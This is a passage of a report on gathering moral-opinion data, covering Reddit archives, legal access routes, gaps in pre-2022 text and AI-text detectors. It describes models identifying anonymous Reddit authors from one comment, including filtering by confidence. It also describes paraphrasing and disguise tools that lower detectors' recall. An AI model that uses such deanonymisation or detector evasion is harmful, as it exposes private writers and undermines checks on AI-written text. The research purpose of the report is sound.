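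Researchers also have a strong case for access, because nobody can fully check or extend a study like that of Yudkin and colleagues without the original threads. The block on the Wayback Machine has also stopped the Internet Archive from making dated copies of new discussions. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) compares similar blocks by newspapers to forbidding libraries to keep back issues. The comparison fits Reddit less well, because someone asking for advice about a marriage, unlike a reporter writing for the record, may want the thread to disappear.

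New AI developers complain that Reddit restricted access after their competitors had already copied its archives. Companies that copied Reddit before 2023 may still have their copies, while a company founded in 2026 has to buy a license or do without. Desai and colleagues found that leading models recognize many Reddit users, which suggests that the models were trained on a lot of Reddit text, though it doesn't show how the developers obtained it.

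### Removing usernames no longer protects people

Deleting usernames from forum data gives the writers less protection now than researchers could reasonably expect when they published such data in 2020. Desai and colleagues tested this by giving models a single Reddit comment and asking who wrote it, with no web search, list of candidates or other samples of the person's writing. Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct account for 69 percent of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the previous year.

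The same model identified less active people much less often. It named the right account for 31 percent of all the comments, but for 13 percent of those by people with 1 to 50 posts and 2 percent of those by people with no posts. Accuracy also varied by forum, from 79 percent on one about the programming language C++ to 13 percent on one about anthropology, so the rate on a moral forum could be quite different from the overall rate.

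The risk is greater than the averages suggest because the model's confidence helps show which of its answers are right. Across all the kinds of writing in the study, when Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25 percent or more, it was right 87 percent of the time. Someone trying to expose people could run an archive through the model and keep only the confident answers.

Many people who ask about a delicate matter on r/AmItheAsshole create a new account for that one post. This probably still helps, because the account has no earlier posts from which a model could have learned its habits. But if the same person has another account with thousands of posts, a model might recognize the style and name that account. The study did not test this. A username is also not a legal name, but years of posts under it often reveal the user's town, job and children's ages.

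Deleting old posts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, and having an AI rewrite a text lowered the models' accuracy without eliminating the risk. Rewriting would also ruin the moral data by replacing the person's words with a model's. Collectors can still take less convenient precautions, such as excluding the most active accounts, changing or removing mentions of places and jobs, and requiring researchers to sign an agreement before reading the full text. However, excluding the most active accounts could remove many of the most thoughtful replies.

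### Proposals for a legal right of access

Burden and colleagues want the law to help newcomers obtain data from before 2022. They first consider European competition law, which offers three possible tools. Regulators can strike down contracts that unfairly restrict competition, such as a platform's agreement to license its data to only one developer. They can make a company share data as a condition of approving a merger. They can also act against a dominant company that abuses its position by refusing access without a good reason.

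None of these looks promising for forum archives. Reddit has licensed its data to both Google and OpenAI, which suggests that neither has exclusive rights. The merger rules apply only when somebody is buying a company. To prove abuse, a newcomer would have to define a market that Reddit dominates and show that Reddit's conduct shuts out competitors. Since Reddit sells licenses, the argument would probably be about whether the price is unfair, which is harder to prove than a flat refusal. Reddit could also cite its users' privacy as a justification.

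Burden and colleagues are pessimistic too. Such cases take years, and it isn't clear whether a winner would receive a copy of the data or only permission to train on it where it is stored. Germany passed a rule for data access claims in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective. Young companies that depend on investors would rather work with a large platform than sue it.

Their second proposal would require holders of large clean collections to give access to anyone with a demonstrable need, for a fee based on reasonable costs. They compare this with patents that are essential to a technical standard, which the owners license on fair terms, and with treaties under which users of genetic resources share the benefits with the countries that supplied them. A global fund could collect the fees, charge more for commercially important uses and give noncommercial researchers free access.

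This would help a university or a small developer more than a lawsuit would, but it would do little for the people who wrote the posts. If Reddit had divided Google's reported $60 million a year equally among the 73 million people who used the site each day at the end of 2023, each would have received about 82 cents. Paying posters also isn't the same as getting their consent. A fair version would have to let them refuse, and the people most likely to refuse are those with painful stories, so the collection would gradually lose some of its most serious cases.

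The third proposal is a data trustee, an independent body that would store what remains from before 2022, add later text that it could verify, and control access. The advantages for moral data are that a trustee could freeze the contents on a known date, keep the original wording and handle all deletion requests in one place. Developers might use federated learning, in which they send a model to the data and get back only the changes to its internal numbers. But this wouldn't help a psychologist who needs to read the threads, and models sometimes memorize passages from their training text.

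Burden and colleagues acknowledge that private writing, unlike steel from sunken ships, can leak people's secrets, and that a single huge store of it could do enormous harm if someone hacked it or deliberately contaminated it. Models that can identify an author from one comment increase that danger. Burden and colleagues also suggest that data from 2024 may still be clean enough for training. That may be true, but 2024 data would not be suitable as a baseline, because the Zurich accounts were already commenting on r/changemyview that November.

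A trustee for moral data could start much smaller than the proposed new international institution. A university library could hold one forum's threads up to November 2022, with the platform's permission and a procedure for deletion. This would require a contract and a modest budget.

### Lawful routes and what they cost

Until the law changes, a collector has roughly five options:

| Route | Price | Other costs |
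|---|---|---|
| Published datasets, such as Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and *Winning Arguments* | Free | Short periods, other people's selection rules, and posts whose writers may since have deleted them |
| Older public copies of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | Free | The collector must credit the writers and share adapted versions on the same terms; the range of disputes is narrower |
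| Reddit's data interface | Free for limited noncommercial use; 24 cents per 1,000 requests at the 2023 rate | Reddit's terms forbid training models on posts without the rights holders' permission, and old threads are hard to find |
| A license from Reddit | By negotiation; Google reportedly pays $60 million a year | Duties to remove deleted posts, and dependence on renewal |
| Donations from the people who wrote the posts | Recruitment, payment and staff time | Volunteers may be unusual, and each can give permission only for their own words |

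The published datasets are the obvious starting point for studying how people made moral judgments before chatbots. They predate ChatGPT, so an original copy can't contain text written after its release. They are less suitable for testing models, because the models have probably been trained on them.

Stack Exchange has sites about parenting, the workplace and getting along with other people. Posts are under a license that allows reuse, and the Internet Archive has copies from before 2022. But moderators close purely opinion-based questions, so the sites contain more practical advice than open moral disagreement.

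Permission is a bigger obstacle than price when collecting threads through Reddit's API. If each thread needed only one request, fetching 369,161 threads, as many as Yudkin and colleagues studied, would cost about $89 at the 2023 rate or take about two and a half days at the free limit of 100 requests a minute. But the API lists only around the latest thousand posts in a forum, so the collector would need to get older posts' identifiers elsewhere. Training a model on the results would require separate permission.

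Old Pushshift copies still circulate online and would solve the problem of finding threads, but using them is risky. They contain posts that people later deleted, and Reddit's lawsuits have made the legal position of anyone who uses them uncertain. European research organizations have somewhat more legal freedom, because a 2019 EU directive lets them copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access, even if a contract forbids it, but privacy law still applies.

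Asking users to donate their own data is the slowest route, but it deals best with consent. European users have a legal right to a copy of their data from Reddit and can pass it on to a researcher. A project could pay 2,000 people $10 each, for a total of $20,000, and ask them when they wrote each post and whether they had any help. Each donated file would contain one person's posts and comments without other people's replies, so the project would get many separate judgments but few complete arguments.

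## Finding the moral questions that text from before 2022 does not answer

Once collectors have the books, records and threads they can lawfully get, they can use a gap audit to find out which moral questions this material can help with. They list the questions the collection should serve, search for each under the names people used before chatbots, and sort the questions by what they find. Questions about AI are the obvious test for an archive that ends in November 2022. People had written about most of them by then, but often in fiction or about much weaker technology.

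### How to run the audit

The list of questions has to come from outside the pre-2022 text, such as from recent advice columns, surveys and complaints to companies, because a list drawn from the old text would contain only what people had already discussed. Each entry should be about what somebody may or must do. For example, "AI companions" is too broad to search for, but "May a company change an AI companion's personality when its users are attached to it?" is specific enough.

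The collector then rewrites each question without mentioning the technology and lists older words for the subject. Someone interested in chatbots that imitate the dead could search for "séance," "medium" and "talking at the grave." The technology also has several names, so a search for "griefbot" alone would miss much of the discussion. The University of Georgia's *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* reports that some researchers find "griefbots," "deathbots" and "ghostbots" reductive and prefer "chatbots of the dead," while one user calls his a "memorial companion."

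After reading a sample of the results, the collector puts each question in one of four classes:

- Well covered: people judged real cases much like today's.
- Different facts: people judged real cases that raise the same moral issue, but with other technology or on another scale.
- Hypothetical only: the question appears in fiction, philosophy or forecasts, and nobody describes living through it.
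- Absent: a careful search finds nothing relevant.

Hypothetical writing can contain good arguments, but it has no testimony from experience, and it can mislead. Jack Manning, a doctoral candidate who studied people chatting with AI imitations of their dead, expected them to find it creepy, as in the television series *Black Mirror*. He told CU Boulder that he was "completely wrong" and that people thought it was amazing. (People who strongly objected to the idea were probably less likely to take part.)

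Absence is the hardest finding to establish. Suppose someone reads 3,000 random posts from a collection of 369,161 forum posts, the size of the one Yudkin and colleagues used, and finds nothing about companion chatbots. When none of *n* sampled posts mentions a subject, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of all posts that do is about 3/*n*. Here that is one in a thousand, so the collection could still contain about 370 relevant posts. Keyword searches are better for rare subjects, and a collector can test them by checking whether they find discussions already known to be there. It also helps to note whether a question is missing from one collection or from all earlier writing, because more old text can fill only the first kind of gap.

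Something can be morally at stake even when there is little debate about it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) explains that a technology can set off open controversy about values or settle into new routines without much public discussion. Email programs were suggesting whole phrases years before ChatGPT, and few people seem to have asked whether it was honest to send them.

### Six questions that sound new

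| Question | Older words to search for | Writing from before November 2022 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it unwise or disloyal to be attached to an AI companion? | Imaginary friend, pen pal, virtual pet | Posts by users of Replika, a companion app from 2017 | Different facts: weaker chatbots, fewer users |
| May a mourner have a chatbot imitate the dead? | Séance, medium, talking at the grave | Fiction, and a few real cases from 2016 on | Mostly hypothetical |
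| May someone clone another person's voice? | Forgery, impersonation, deepfake | Frauds, and a 2021 dispute over a documentary that imitated the late chef Anthony Bourdain | Well covered for fraud; different facts otherwise |
| Must a writer disclose AI help with a personal letter? | Secretary, ghostwriter, form letter | Letter manuals, hired writers, greeting cards | Different facts |
| Who answers for what a delegated agent does? | Servant, steward, employee, autopilot | Law and ethics of employers' responsibility | Different facts |
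| How should people treat AI that may be sentient? | Robot, android, animal suffering | Novels, films and philosophy | Mostly hypothetical |

All six questions appear in text from before 2022, and several are older than they seem. Westword's *Artificial resurrection* dates the *Black Mirror* story about a chatbot of a dead man to 2013. The reference list of *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) includes a Bloomberg article from October 2016 about using AI to talk to the dead. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) discuss two other cases: James Vlahos's "Dadbot," which began while his father was alive to take part, and Joshua Barbeau's use of Project December after a death. Vlahos wrote about his in 2017, and a newspaper told Barbeau's story in 2021. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins points out that machine-written love letters came up in George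 Bernard Shaw's 1898 play *Candida*.

Before the cutoff, people were also asking whether real AI systems, not just fictional ones, were sentient. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and many people argued about it. In a survey of 3,500 Americans that ran from 2021 to 2023, summarized in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), 20 percent thought some AI was already sentient, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 percent supported a ban on developing it.

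The real gaps are in more specific questions. In early 2023 the makers of Replika cut back its sexual conversations, and distressed users filled a Reddit forum with posts. An archive ending a few months earlier can hardly address whether a company wrongs people by changing a chatbot companion they are attached to. Another gap concerns relatives who disagree, as when a man makes a chatbot of his mother and his sister thinks it has started saying things their mother never would. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public pages of 93 memorial, companion and imitation services and found that the pages of 82 gave little information about how anyone could object.

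### What people say about companions and chatbots of the dead

Recent surveys show how much the older text leaves out. In a May 2026 survey of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 31 percent called their chatbot a friend, 53 percent did not, and 15 percent said it was "more complicated than that" (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). These users make up 27 percent of adults online, though they include people who chat with AI just to amuse themselves. Romance with AI is much less popular. In a survey of 1,000 adults, 92 percent said they were unlikely to consider it (Verasight, *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner*, 2026).

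People's answers about infidelity with AI depend heavily on the question. Talker Research found that 24 percent of Americans think flirting with AI counts as cheating. In a survey reported in iHeart's *Only Half Of Adults Consider An AI Romance Cheating* (2025), 49 percent called a romantic or intimate relationship with AI cheating, and another 17 percent called it cheating but acceptable. Both are commercial polls and deserve little weight individually, but the gap between 24 and 66 percent is a reason not to look for a single public view of AI and fidelity.

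Most people dislike the idea of a chatbot that imitates the dead. Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one* reports a survey by an estate-planning company in which 76 percent of Ontarians said they would not want their partner turned into one. Another company, Empathy, surveyed more than 6,000 bereaved adults and found that 23 percent were comfortable with AI recreating a loved one's voice. Manning's participants had tried such a chatbot, which may explain some of the difference. An archive that stops in 2022 contains very few first-hand accounts of the experience, though many people had written about what they imagined it would be like.

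### Three kinds of novelty

Old principles already cover some questions that involve new facts. If a caller uses a cloned voice to convince a woman that her grandson needs bail money, earlier writing about fraud still applies, because the cloning only makes the lie more convincing. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) argues that people too readily treat AI as morally new, which gives developers an excuse not to learn the norms that already govern medicine, teaching or finance. A collector who marks every question about AI as unanswered by earlier text would make the same mistake.

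In other cases, familiar principles conflict in a new way. A widower may grieve as he likes, his wife had some right to decide what others would say in her name, and her children have a claim to the family's letters and recordings. The archive supports each of these principles, but they rarely conflicted while a widower could only imagine his wife's answers. A chatbot brings them into conflict by producing new sentences in her voice that other people can hear. Her consent would help, but Shi and DiFranzo argue that consent given once is not enough, because the company may change the model, relatives may inherit it, and its output may reach strangers. In one of their cases, outsiders published synthetic videos of the late Chinese entertainer Qiao Renliang, and his family objected.

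The hardest questions are those for which people lack settled concepts. Aristotle held that a man's love of wine isn't friendship, because the wine can't love him back and he doesn't wish it well for its own sake. One respondent in the companion survey similarly wrote that AI can make a person feel cared for without caring. But a chatbot replies, remembers and consoles, so the comparison with wine is imperfect. The 15 percent who chose "more complicated than that" may have been accurately reporting that they had no word for the relationship.

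Questions about AI sentience are harder still. While people who agree on the facts of a fraud usually agree on the verdict, they can agree on everything an AI program does and still not know whether it is sentient and can be wronged. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, had to define "moral consideration" for its respondents and explain that it need not be as much as a human deserves.

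### Is it wrong to have a chatbot write a condolence letter?

People had help with such letters long before chatbots. *How to Write Letters*, a 1922 manual by Mary Owens Crowther, prints several condolence letters for readers to imitate. It also shows an engraved card of thanks for the bereaved to send, with a blank for the name. Crowther warned against "mushy sentiment" but evidently saw nothing dishonest in following a model.

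Hired writers are another precedent. One of the classics Crowther included is the letter Abraham Lincoln sent in 1864 to Lydia Bixby, who was said to have lost five sons in the Civil War, though at least two survived. A linguist who studied the letter's style in 1988 thought Lincoln wrote it, but *Attributing the Bixby Letter using n-gram tracing* (Grieve, Clarke and colleagues, 2018) analyzed its word and letter sequences by computer and concluded that his secretary John Hay did. If so, the letter still served much of its purpose, because Lincoln was offering the thanks of the republic and presidents could delegate that, though a letter to his own sister would have been different.

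Etiquette writers put sincerity above eloquence. The Emily Post Institute's *Sympathy Notes and Letters* advises people to "say what you truly feel," and a single sincere line is enough. According to guidance from Notre Dame de Namur University, people who try to write better than they speak end up sounding affected. But a poor writer should still try. In 2020 Daniel Post Senning, an etiquette author, told AARP that the biggest mistake with a condolence note is not sending it.

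A careful reader could work out from this material a reasonable rule that borrowed words are acceptable if the writer means them and they don't mislead the reader about anything that matters. By that rule, a man does nothing wrong if he asks a chatbot for help because he is stuck, gives it his own memories of the dead woman, and cuts whatever he doesn't mean, which is much what Crowther's readers did.

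The old rule is now harder to apply. Readers could recognize formulas copied from a manual, such as "please accept my deepest sympathy", and know that they had taken little effort. A chatbot can turn a name and two facts into a letter that looks as if somebody spent an evening remembering the person who died, and the reader usually can't tell that a chatbot wrote it.

Chatbots can make a personal letter weaker evidence that its writer cares. Suppose half of a widow's acquaintances care about her a great deal and half hardly at all. Before chatbots, 60 percent of those who care would write her a personal letter, and 10 percent of the rest. The chance that a letter came from someone who cares is then 60/(60 + 10), or 86 percent. If chatbots make writing so easy that 90 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second send one, the chance falls to 90/(90 + 60), or 60 percent. These figures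 are invented, but the chance would also fall with any similar ones. This also hurts a friend who wrote every word alone, because the widow can't distinguish that letter from the rest and will believe it less.

But she may not make this adjustment. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) finds that readers still form overly positive impressions of people from their messages, even though AI use is widespread. If she doesn't adjust, honest writers lose nothing for now, but she wrongly believes that certain people care about her.

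Readers tend to mind when they know that a message was written with AI. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who gave various tasks to AI. Participants saw those who used it for personal messages as less caring and less trustworthy, even if they finished the work alone, had good reasons and were open about it. Similarly, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that readers learned less about the sender's moral character from messages labeled as AI-assisted. Disclosure therefore prevents deception but may make a message less comforting, which gives people a reason not to disclose.

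More than effort counts. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people felt that their own AI-assisted creative work was less authentic, even after the analysis controlled for effort. The amount of love they felt they had put in explained more than effort did. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most participants took another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. Her mother had used it to pay her more attention. By contrast, One Foot Tsunami's *Don’t Let A.I. Write a Eulogy* (2026) quotes the writer Dan Brooks on a funeral where a friend of his felt he had heard "a computer save a man from thinking about his dead friend."

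It is wrong to send a chatbot's letter instead of thinking about the dead and the bereaved, while letting the reader believe the sender did that thinking. It is worse if the letter contains invented memories, because people may keep and reread such letters for years. Getting help with wording isn't wrong. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI help for people who write to others in distress, supports this distinction, because writers' sense that a reply was their own depended on who started and directed the writing, not on how much text the AI supplied. Some participants still feared that a reader would think the writer "couldn't even be bothered."

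Text from before 2022 can't settle whether a reader is entitled to assume that a personal letter was written without help unless the writer says otherwise, because that depends on what people now expect of each other. If everyone came to assume some AI help, as they assume that the sender of a greeting card didn't write its verse, not mentioning it would mislead nobody.

### When analogy works and how it fails

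The condolence example relied on an analogy to the manual, but other analogies were available. In the 1897 play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote for him, which suggests that secret help with a letter is a serious deception. The two analogies conflict, but Roxane relied on the words as evidence of what Christian was like, while someone who receives two formal sentences of sympathy does not rely on them that way. This difference explains both verdicts and gives a rule that secret help is a serious deception when the recipient relies on the words to judge what the sender is like.

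An analogy succeeds when the reasons for the old verdict also apply to the new case and nothing important has been added. Suppose a landlord tells his steward to collect the rent by any means, and the steward threatens a tenant's children. The landlord is responsible because he chose the steward, gave a reckless order, stood to gain and could have supervised him. All four reasons apply if he gives the same order to a software agent. The steward would share the blame, but the software can't be ashamed, pay damages or go to prison. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" for learning machines whose behavior their makers can't predict. The old cases therefore show that the landlord is responsible, but not who should bear the steward's share of the blame.

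An otherwise good comparison can also fail because of a difference in scale. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) notes that moral frameworks for conduct in small communities may be a poor guide in a world of global networks. John Hay wrote for one president, but a chatbot that words condolences for millions of people could make grief sound the same everywhere. People judging a secretary never had to consider that effect.

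The clearest sign that older text doesn't answer a moral question is that equally good analogies support opposite verdicts and nobody can find a feature that decides between them. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) quotes one user who said that a chatbot of the dead is "not really very different" from talking at a grave. Another user called it "nasty as hell," especially when it imitated a child. A fitting analogy for the second view is a medium who charges parents for messages from their dead daughter. Both analogies leave out something that matters. Unlike a grave, the chatbot answers, and unlike the medium's clients, its user isn't deceived about where the messages come from.

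People know that how they should treat a possibly sentient AI depends on whether it feels pain, but they can't check whether it does. If it does, the right comparison is an animal, and if it doesn't, the right comparison is a character in a novel. Older writing about animals and fictional characters doesn't help people decide which comparison applies.

Collectors can test for this kind of failure before relying on an analogy by asking one person to find the old case that best supports permitting something and another to find the one that best supports forbidding it. They then change one detail at a time to see which details change the verdict. If the answer still depends on who chose the comparison, they list the question as a gap, which they will need judgments from people who have faced the new situation to fill.

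## Screening opinion and argument written since 2022

People who have talked to a chatbot imitating a dead parent, or lost a companion app they were attached to, can only have written about it recently, when a chatbot might have written any letter or op-ed. Anyone collecting human writing about these experiences needs a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text or supplied its ideas. A detector's recall is the share of AI-influenced texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags by mistake. Both figures are needed to judge a detector, since a program that flagged every text would have perfect recall.

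### How detectors work

Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. The developer gathers a large number of human texts, usually from before ChatGPT, and has language models write a similar number. The developer then trains the classifier to give high scores to the AI texts and low scores to the human ones, and chooses a threshold, for instance the score that only 1 percent of a separate set of human texts exceed. Old writing is therefore useful for screening new writing as well as for its own content.

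A classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, including accidents of how the examples were collected. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, examined DetectRL, a popular collection for training and testing detectors. They found that 94.7 percent of the texts an early Claude model had written for it began with a phrase such as "Here is." A classifier trained on these texts relied heavily on those words. It could score well on similar test data but miss an AI-written letter whose sender had deleted the first line. Anyone could also make a human text look AI-written by adding such a line.

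Statistical tests use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, with the same kind of surprise score that Luo and colleagues used to check vintage models for leaks. Models tend to produce probable words, so their writing usually has a low score. But an unusual request, such as one for a letter of advice from a Victorian lighthouse keeper, can produce unusual words. A test called Binoculars allows for this by comparing the text's score with a second score, which measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same passage are to another model. A sermon that quotes the Beatitudes at length will look predictable whoever wrote it, because the Beatitudes appear so often in models' training data.

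The third method is to ask a leading general-purpose model. Desai and colleagues, whose work on naming anonymous human authors is discussed above, also tested this. They gave each model one text at a time, without web access, and asked it to list telling features with quotations, then estimate how much of the prose and the ideas came from AI. Listing the features first improved accuracy. For texts in which AI had worded a person's ideas, it raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy about the ideas by more than 10 percentage points.

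This method had a poor reputation until recently. In May 2026, an entrant for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI. The magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and many people mocked the magazine for it. The mockery would have been fair with older models. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could identify the source of both the prose and the ideas in a text. Each could be human or AI, and the four combinations were weighted equally, so guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 27 percent, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 91 percent.

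### Early failures and what has changed

In 2023 Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues showed, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, that paraphrasing software could get AI text past the detectors of the time. They also proved a limit that applies to every detector. Let TV be the total variation distance between AI and human text, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one is then at most

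1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.595, little better than chance. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish how large TV is for any real model. A longer text also gives a detector more evidence, which increases TV.

The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that seven detectors had flagged as AI-written, on average, 61 percent of 91 essays from an English proficiency test. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use common words. A collector who used those detectors would have thrown out much of what immigrants wrote about, for example, their duties to parents abroad.

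*IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared several generations of detectors. The table gives averages over 19 test collections, using each program's own threshold except for EditLens, whose threshold was set to allow about 1 percent false alarms.

| Detector | Method | AI texts flagged (%) | Human texts wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability | 75.3 | 23.0 |
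| Binoculars | Predictability | 40.3 | 1.0 |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 62.1 | 27.0 |
| EditLens-3B | Trained classifier | 81.8 | 0.2 |
| Pangram 4 | Trained classifier, commercial | 97.3 | 0.3 |

They also ran Pangram 4 on 3,909 essays by people learning English, and it classified 100.0 percent of them as human, to the nearest tenth. These essays were different from the ones used in 2023, and they have been public for years, so a developer could have trained on them. Even so, the improvement is large. Paraphrasing is also less effective against the best detectors than it used to be. Pangram 4 flagged about 95 percent of AI essays run through DIPPER, a paraphrasing program, although another tool for disguising AI text lowered its recall on AI-written peer reviews from 98 to about 79 percent.

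General models now detect AI-generated text about as well as the best classifiers. Desai and colleagues tested both on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, mostly peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and web pages. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model, and Pangram 4.1, a classifier, each caught about 97 percent of the entirely AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human-written English texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

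The best general models did less well when AI had reworded or polished a person's ideas, recognizing the prose as AI-written in 77 to 83 percent of cases. Part of the shortfall arises because the category includes any text that has passed through a model, and in one dataset the lightest edits typically changed only 2 percent of the words. A collector of moral opinions could ignore edits that small for most purposes.

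False alarms are harder to measure on new writing, because nobody knows for certain who wrote it. Desai and colleagues collected 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model they tested. Of the articles that Pangram labeled human, between 0.5 and 5 percent received an AI label, depending on the model. Some of these may be AI texts that Pangram missed, perhaps from newer models. But a collector can't assume that the very low false positive rates measured on older text will hold for this year's op-eds.

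Old text can also make a detector look more accurate than it is, because dates in the text may show that it predates language models. Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a text was that old in 9.5 percent of its explanations for wholly human texts. When it made the same argument about AI prose that expressed a person's ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80 to 35 percent. Dates seldom decided the verdict, since changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four verdicts for any of the three leading models. Still, a collector who tests a detector on letters from 2015 should remove the dates first.

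### What a detector finds on opinion pages

Op-eds are an obvious source of recent moral argument, but they contain more AI text than the news in the same papers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran an earlier version of Pangram on articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Among articles published from June to September 2025, it flagged 4.5 percent of 3,420 opinion pieces and 0.7 percent of news articles.

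Few of these flags are likely to be false alarms. Among 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, the same detector flagged five, or 0.1 percent. At that rate, about three of the roughly 156 pieces flagged in the summer of 2025 would be mistakes. The detector labeled 86.5 percent of the flagged pieces "mixed," meaning that some passages looked human and others looked artificial. The label doesn't show whether a writer had a chatbot draft the argument or only used it to polish a few paragraphs.

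Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Veteran columnists were flagged at rates below 0.5 percent. A collector could therefore avoid most AI text by including only work by staff columnists, but the collection would reflect the moral views of a small profession and leave out those of surgeons, governors and bishops.

Advice columns, which have supplied moral data for decades, are affected too. Russell and colleagues report flagged replies in the syndicated column "Dear Annie" and a partly flagged Washington Post reply to a lonely reader. They also describe problems that checking only each article's overall label would miss. One article labeled human contained a quotation that looked AI-generated, probably because the person quoted had sent the reporter a prepared statement. Another reporter appears to have republished AI-assisted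 versions of old stories, so a search for the earlier work might return the newer wording.

The team checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed any use of AI. They emphasize that all their figures come from a detector and don't prove what any particular writer did.

### Who wrote the words and who had the ideas

On August 24, 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an op-ed about the bond market by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. Pangram rated it 100 percent AI-generated, and Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, defended him, arguing that the test is whether a contributor makes their own argument and that Druckenmiller plainly believed what he had published. Rajendhran and colleagues, who describe the dispute, note that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process,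 such as chat logs.

The dispute involves both prose provenance, meaning who or what chose the words, and idea provenance, meaning who or what decided what the text would say, including its claims and their order. Druckenmiller's reply largely settles the question of prose provenance. Gigot's defense also relied on sincerity, which is a separate matter. An investor can sincerely adopt an argument that a chatbot suggested, just as a citizen can sincerely sign a petition that somebody else wrote. Sincerity is enough for a record of what prominent people publicly support, but a collector who wants evidence that people reached a view independently needs to know where the argument came from.

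Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to estimate whether a document's ideas came from a human or an AI. They started with a million English web documents of at least 500 words that Pangram had labeled wholly human or wholly AI, assuming that a document's words and ideas usually come from the same source. A language model turned each document into an outline, giving every item a role, such as "evaluation" or "recommendation," and a short description of the content. Another model then paraphrased the outlines to remove wording carried over from the originals. The researchers trained IdeaLens to predict Pangram's label from the outline alone. They trained a second classifier, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents with the same labels, so any difference in behavior between the two comes from using outlines instead of full text.

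In a test of IdeaLens, models wrote documents from increasingly detailed human plans. IdeaLens flagged the ideas as AI's in 95 percent of the documents when the plan gave only a topic, 86 percent when it added the human author's central theme, and 79 percent when it also gave the order of the sections. The figure fell to 24 percent when the plan described what each section would say, and to 7 percent when the model was also told to add nothing. Pangram 4, which detects AI prose, flagged at least 92 percent at every stage, correctly, since models had written all the documents. When the plans came from AI, IdeaLens flagged more than 96 percent at every stage.

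This distinction could save a lot of useful testimony. Suppose a Polish home carer writes rough notes explaining why she stayed with a dying client after her contract ended, and a chatbot turns them into fluent English. The moral judgment in the finished text is still hers. Across 12 test collections of AI-written prose expressing human ideas, IdeaLens classified 94.7 percent as human, while Pangram 4 classified 43.8 percent as human.

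The researchers created a dataset called TwiceTold for the reverse case, in which people write prose based on AI ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote stories of about 500 words from one-line prompts, and the researchers turned them into outlines by the usual method. Seventeen computer science graduate students and faculty members then wrote 50 stories from the outlines, in person and without seeing the originals. Desai and colleagues later gave the same stories to general models.

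| Detector | Stories flagged for AI prose or ideas (%) |
|---|---|
| ProseLens (prose) | 0 |
| Pangram 4 (prose) | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (ideas) | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (ideas) | 64 |
| IdeaLens (ideas) | 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (ideas) | 98 |

A high detection rate is useful only if the detector rarely flags human ideas. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, also flagged 98 percent of the stories, but it wrongly flagged the ideas in 14.5 percent of wholly human texts. Fable 5.2 flagged none of the 229 wholly human texts it classified, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.3 percent. Its 98 percent detection rate comes from 49 of 50 stories, so even if the stories were independent, its true recall on this kind of text could be as low as about 90 percent.

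### Moral argument may be harder to screen than stories

The TwiceTold results may not carry over to moral argument. The 17 writers produced about three stories each, so the 50 stories are not fully independent, and none was written to persuade. The writers also followed their instructions closely. On average, 94 percent of the items in an outline reappeared in the finished story, mostly in the same order.

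An outline of an invented story contains many distinctive choices, including names. Models often name a character Mara and a town Bellweather, which probably explains why Pangram flagged four stories whose prose was human. When Rajendhran and colleagues replaced the names of people and places with random ones, IdeaLens's average estimate that the ideas came from AI fell from 80 to 69 percent. Moral arguments usually contain fewer such clues. If a letter recommends apologizing to a brother before their mother's funeral because there may not be another chance, the idea could have come from a chatbot or from almost anyone.

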